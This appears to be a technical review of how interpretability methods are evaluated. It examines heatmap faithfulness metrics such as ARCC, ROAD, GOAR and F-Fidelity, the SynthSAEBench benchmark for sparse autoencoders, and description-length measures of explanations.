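Coherency measures how similar the heatmap stays when the method runs again on the image masked by the first heatmap. Complexity is the heatmap's average brightness. The version of ROAD used here is the network's confidence after the least important pixels are removed, minus its confidence after the most important pixels are removed. On a second dataset, of artificial birds assembled from parts, ROAD alone did about as well as ARCC.

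ARCC does detect some worthless maps. A map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere scored well on an older combined metric but badly on ARCC and on ROAD. But ARCC's complexity term explicitly rewards dark maps, and the dataset favours that reward because Domeniconi and colleagues included very small shapes to challenge blob-like maps. When the true mask is small, rewarding small maps will improve a metric's agreement with it, even if the reward has nothing to do with the network. On a satellite image that is almost entirely forest, the same reward could count against the correct map.

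In one example, they raised every value in a heatmap to the power of 1/8, which turns 0.1 into 0.75. The order of the pixels didn't change, so ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. They present this as an advantage, because ARCC responds to the values as well as their order. It is an advantage only if the original values were more accurate than the transformed ones, which the example doesn't establish.

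The mask is also an uncertain standard. The networks were about 99% accurate, which shows that they used the shapes but doesn't show which parts they used. If a network recognised a square from a quarter of its pixels, an accurate map of those pixels would have a similarity of 0.5 to the mask, while a map that filled the whole square would have a similarity of 1.

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, show how much a heatmap's score depends on the way researchers draw the ground truth. They represented the same objects as filled regions, outlines, boxes and single points, and compared heatmaps from four methods with each representation. Grad-CAM's compact maps tended to do best when scored by their overlap with boxes, while the other methods' maps often did better with points or outlines. Converting the heatmaps to black and white before scoring also changed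 which representation suited a method best, for one of the four methods on brain scans and three of the four on lung scans. The researchers conclude that close agreement with a mask doesn't establish faithfulness.

### Planting 16,384 features

Masks can't provide a known answer for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so *SynthSAEBench* generates artificial activations from known features. It gives each of 16,384 features its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions can't all be perpendicular because there are more features than dimensions, and the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The most common feature is meant to appear in 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%.

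The features also depend on one another. Most of them form trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Features directly under the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", exclude each other. Others tend to occur together. An input has 34 active features on average, which is the true L0.

The benchmark's SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real language model probably has more features than an SAE has latents. One score is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Another pairs each latent with a distinct feature and averages the similarity of their directions. A third, F1, treats each latent as a detector for the feature it most resembles, and combines how often the detector is right when it fires with the share of the feature's appearances it catches.

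The researchers compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside a larger one, recovered the features best on both measures, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick one latent at a time, subtract its contribution and then pick the latent that best fits what is left. They reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly.

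To find out why, the researchers varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, since directions overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, the other designs reconstructed less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed more but recovered the features less well. Matching Pursuit seems to have used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce its error. *Sparse but Wrong* had shown that the wrong L0 can make a worse dictionary reconstruct better, and here the encoder had the same effect.

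The activations contained the information needed to do better. Ordinary classifiers trained on the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974.

### What a planted feature takes for granted

One objection is that a benchmark made of sparse, one-dimensional features will favour dictionaries designed to find them. The recovery score pairs one latent with one direction, so a dictionary that used a group of latents to describe a plane would get no credit for the grouping. The benchmark also contains no planes to find. The planted trees may also suit Matryoshka SAEs, whose smaller dictionaries have to learn general features before specific ones.

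*SynthSAEBench* replies that it is a "lower-bound test". SAEs are designed for features that are single directions, so a design that can't find such features when they certainly exist is unlikely to work on a real model. The results also weaken a common defence of SAEs that do badly on language models, which is that the models' features may not be single directions. The benchmark's features are single directions, and no SAE design recovered them perfectly.

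This is a good reply for SAEs that fail, but it doesn't justify using the benchmark to rank SAEs that do well. The ranking depends partly on what the designers planted in the artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead through most changes to that data, but when the strength of each feature varied more from input to input, SAEs with the original sparsity penalty matched the directions best. The reply also covers only SAEs built to find single directions. A dictionary built to find planes might do badly on this benchmark and still describe the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B well.

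The paper acknowledges that real features may not all be linear and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include in the artificial data. It recommends using the benchmark alongside tests on language models. The two kinds of test agree on several points, including the high scores of Matryoshka SAEs. This agreement is some evidence that the artificial data resembles data from real models in the ways that matter for those results.

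A fairer set of benchmarks would plant the same amount of information in several shapes, such as lines, planes and curves, and report how well each dictionary recovers each shape. *SynthSAEBench* names curved features as a future extension but says that evaluating SAEs on them is difficult.

### Changing the coordinates

Researchers can check a test by planting known answers, or redesign it so that a property that shouldn't matter can't affect the result. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) applies the second approach to the coordinates used to describe the input.

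Suppose images have two pixels, and the two classes lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. An explanation correctly gives both pixels equal weight. If ROAR, the original retraining test, removes one pixel, the other still separates the classes perfectly, so the explanation scores badly. The same images can also be described by the sum and the difference of their pixels. The classes then lie at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the explanation puts all its weight on the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves nothing to tell the classes apart, so the same explanation gets a perfect score.

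GOAR treats the attribution map as a direction instead of using it to remove coordinates. It moves each image against that direction by gradually increasing amounts, then trains a new classifier on the results. In the example, moving $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ against their attributions brings both to $(0, 0)$, whichever coordinates we use. Moving them further separates them again, with their sides swapped. GOAR therefore counts an image as a success if the new classifier has misclassified it at any distance so far.

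Subtracting a heatmap from a picture can leave a visible pattern that reveals the class, as the holes in ROAR can. To remove the pattern, Park and colleagues add a little noise to each altered image and clean the result with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones. Without this step, every method they tested looked worse than random attributions.

One test of GOAR used artificial data with 64 coordinates, each carrying information about the class, and mixed the correct attribution with increasing amounts of noise. GOAR gave better scores to the less noisy versions, while ROAR and ROAD failed to distinguish between them. On three tabular datasets with a known answer, GOAR's results correlated positively with all six measures of agreement with that answer, while ROAR's correlated negatively with all six.

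Removing the dependence on coordinates doesn't remove every shape preference. The diffusion model is trained to erase noise, and speckle resembles noise, so the model may undo much of a change based on a speckled map. The test would then show little effect even if the network relied on exactly those pixels. A smooth change is more likely to survive. Comparing random speckle with random blobs would settle whether the test favours smooth maps, but Park and colleagues report no such comparison. The plain gradient, which is usually speckled, was among their best methods, so any preference for smooth maps was too weak to decide their ranking.

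GOAR also trains a new classifier, so it still measures the information about the class in the data more than the information the original network used. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when an explanation is meant only to rank them.

### Holding the amount of removal constant

Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to judge every explanation method with the same copy of the network, trained on images with random parts missing. The test also limits how much of the image any explanation can remove. If an explanation selects $s$ of an image's $N$ pixels, the test removes a random fraction

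$$\alpha = \min\!\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

of them, where $\beta$ is the largest share removed during training and $\alpha_0$ is a fraction the researcher chooses.

In an image of 1,000 pixels, with $\beta$ at 10% and $\alpha_0$ at one half, an explanation of 100 pixels loses 50 and one of 200 loses 100. Explanations of 400 or 800 pixels also lose 100, so a large explanation can't score well merely because most of the picture has been removed.

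Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the test can even recover the right size. Suppose that 200 pixels matter equally, the others hardly matter, and the explanation ranks them correctly:

| Pixels selected | Pixels removed | Important pixels removed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 800 | 100 | 25 |

The score is highest when the explanation selects 200 pixels, so the peak shows how many pixels matter. A test that always favoured small or large explanations would not show this.

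But the proof assumes that the network's accuracy depends only on how many important pixels remain, not on where they are. In photographs, position matters a lot, as Song and colleagues showed by comparing random pixels with a random rectangle. The limit on removal also controls only how many pixels are missing, not how densely they are packed. For the two gazelle maps, each with 5,000 pixels, removing half takes out 2,500, or 5% of the picture. With the scattered map, about 5% of the pixels are missing from every part of the picture, while with the disc, half of the pixels are missing from one small area. If the copy was trained only on images with 10% of the pixels missing at random, the picture with scattered removal will resemble its training images and the one with the damaged disc won't.

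Removing a random half of the disc still makes the comparison fairer than removing all of it, because the remaining pixels give some information about the missing ones. The improvement also matters less for text, since the plain removal test already ranked explanations almost perfectly on two text datasets. Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests where the model tolerates missing inputs.

### Counting the bits

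Description length treats an explanation as a message. The sender wants a receiver to be able to reproduce what the network did, and has to send both the explanation and any corrections it needs:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the explanation} + \text{bits for its errors}.$$

Suppose an explanation predicts a yes-or-no classifier's answers on 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The sender needs about 464 bits to specify which 100, because there are so many possible sets. Another explanation gets 20 wrong, and listing those takes about 138 bits. The more accurate explanation has the shorter total description if stating it takes no more than 326 extra bits.

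Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs. They don't count the bits for errors but compare dictionaries that have the same reconstruction error. For each input, the sender states which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, the cost is at most about

$$\text{L0} \times (B + \log_2 D).$$

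A larger dictionary can reduce L0, but it takes more bits to identify each active latent. A public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token if each active latent's strength is stored in 7 bits. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

The other extreme is a lookup table with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 is 1, the lowest possible, but naming the latent takes about 2,000 bits. The formula gives a total of 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied by $B$ instead of adding it, but the lookup table needs more bits than the SAE either way. They acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair to the alternatives, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance. But the calculation also leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary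 itself, and the lookup table would need an enormous number of them.

They also trained SAEs on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest ones learned latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small dots. The SAE with the shortest description learned something like pen strokes, which could be combined to form different digits. Selecting for short descriptions therefore doesn't favour the sparsest code the way selecting for low L0 does.

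### A sparser code with a longer description

For example, suppose features A and B are each present on half of the inputs, independently of each other. One dictionary has a latent for A and a latent for B, so its L0 is 1. Another has three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "both", and never activates more than one at a time. Its L0 is 0.75, and it reconstructs the activations equally well.

If a latent is active with probability $p$, an efficient code needs on average

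$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits to say whether it is active. For the first dictionary this is $2H(0.5) = 2$ bits. For the second it is $3H(0.25) \approx 2.43$ bits, so the sparser code costs more.

However, the difference comes from describing each latent separately. A sender could instead describe the combination at once. There are four equally likely combinations (neither, A alone, B alone and both), so this takes 2 bits with either dictionary, and description length no longer favours the denser one.

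The choice of code can also favour the sparser dictionary. Suppose half the inputs mention an animal and half those animals are birds. One dictionary has latents for "animal" and "bird", which are both active for a bird. The other has latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never active together.

| Dictionary | L0 | Bits, each latent separately | Bits, all latents together |
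|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| A alone; B alone; both | 0.75 | 2.43 | 2.00 |
| Animal; bird | 0.75 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Bird; other animal | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.50 |

Describing each latent separately favours the denser dictionary for A and B but the sparser one for animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues discuss a code that mentions "bird" only after "animal". With this code, the animal-and-bird dictionary takes 1.50 bits, while they count the full 1.62 bits for the ordinary dictionary. The animal-and-bird dictionary now has the shorter description because the sender may use its structure to save bits but may not do the same for the ordinary dictionary.

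Latents are described separately because people can't keep track of thousands of interactions, so an SAE is useful only if they can understand each latent, or each small tree of latents, without the rest. That requirement is reasonable, but it is based on what is convenient for readers, and the network may still compute with latents that make sense only in combination.

The effect is much larger for heatmaps. Listing which 5,000 of the gazelle photograph's 50,176 pixels a map selects takes about 23,500 bits, whether the map is scattered or a disc. If the language has a word for "disc", the sender can describe the disc by its position and radius in about 23 bits. The disc's description is then about a thousand times shorter than the scattered map's, entirely because of the vocabulary.

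The choice of language can change which of two explanations is shorter. It affects the length of a message only up to a constant, because the sender can always begin with a translator from one programming language to another. A standard defence is that the translator's length becomes negligible with enough data. But a heatmap or a circuit is usually a short message, and the translator could easily be longer than the difference in length between two explanations.

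### The price of a smaller explanation

A single score that ranks every pair of explanations, whatever their shapes, must specify how much extra accuracy justifies extra size. This trade-off doesn't affect the ranking when one explanation is both smaller and more accurate than the other. Usually, though, the larger explanation is more accurate, so the ranking depends on the trade-off chosen.

Researchers have to give an explanation's size some weight, or limit it, to get explanations that people can use. If only faithfulness counts, the whole network is a perfect explanation of itself, and a heatmap that selects every pixel passes the test of whether the selected pixels are enough. Using size only to break ties doesn't help much, because the tiniest gain in accuracy would then justify any number of extra components.

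Many scores do this without stating the rate. In ARCC, if $r$ is the ROAD score and $x$ is the complexity, a small increase in complexity lowers the overall score unless ROAD rises by at least $r^2/(1-x)^2$ times as much. For a map with a complexity of 0.1, this rate is 0.31 if its ROAD score is 0.5 but only 0.05 if its ROAD score is 0.2. Because ARCC uses a harmonic mean, the map with the higher ROAD score needs about six times as large a gain in ROAD to offset the same increase in complexity. CPR and CMD, the area scores for circuits, set a rate by measuring circuit size on a linear scale.

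Description length has the best claim to a principled rate for trading size against error, because it measures both in the same unit. Ayonrinde and colleagues hope that it will make evaluation less subjective. It makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the rate still depends on the code and on how much data the explanation has to cover. In the yes-or-no classifier example, the more accurate explanation could be 326 bits longer and still score as well. With 10,000 images and the same error rates, it could be about 3,270 bits longer. When researchers fix the error instead of counting it, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, the result depends on how much error they allow, since the dictionary with the shortest description under a loose limit may be unable to meet a strict one.

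Researchers who report accuracy and size separately don't have to agree on a rate for trading one against the other. They can also report the rate at which the ranking of two explanations would reverse. Someone debugging a medical classifier might accept a much longer explanation to avoid 80 errors than someone who wants a rough idea of how the classifier works. These two people will still choose the same explanation if their rates fall on the same side of the reversal point.
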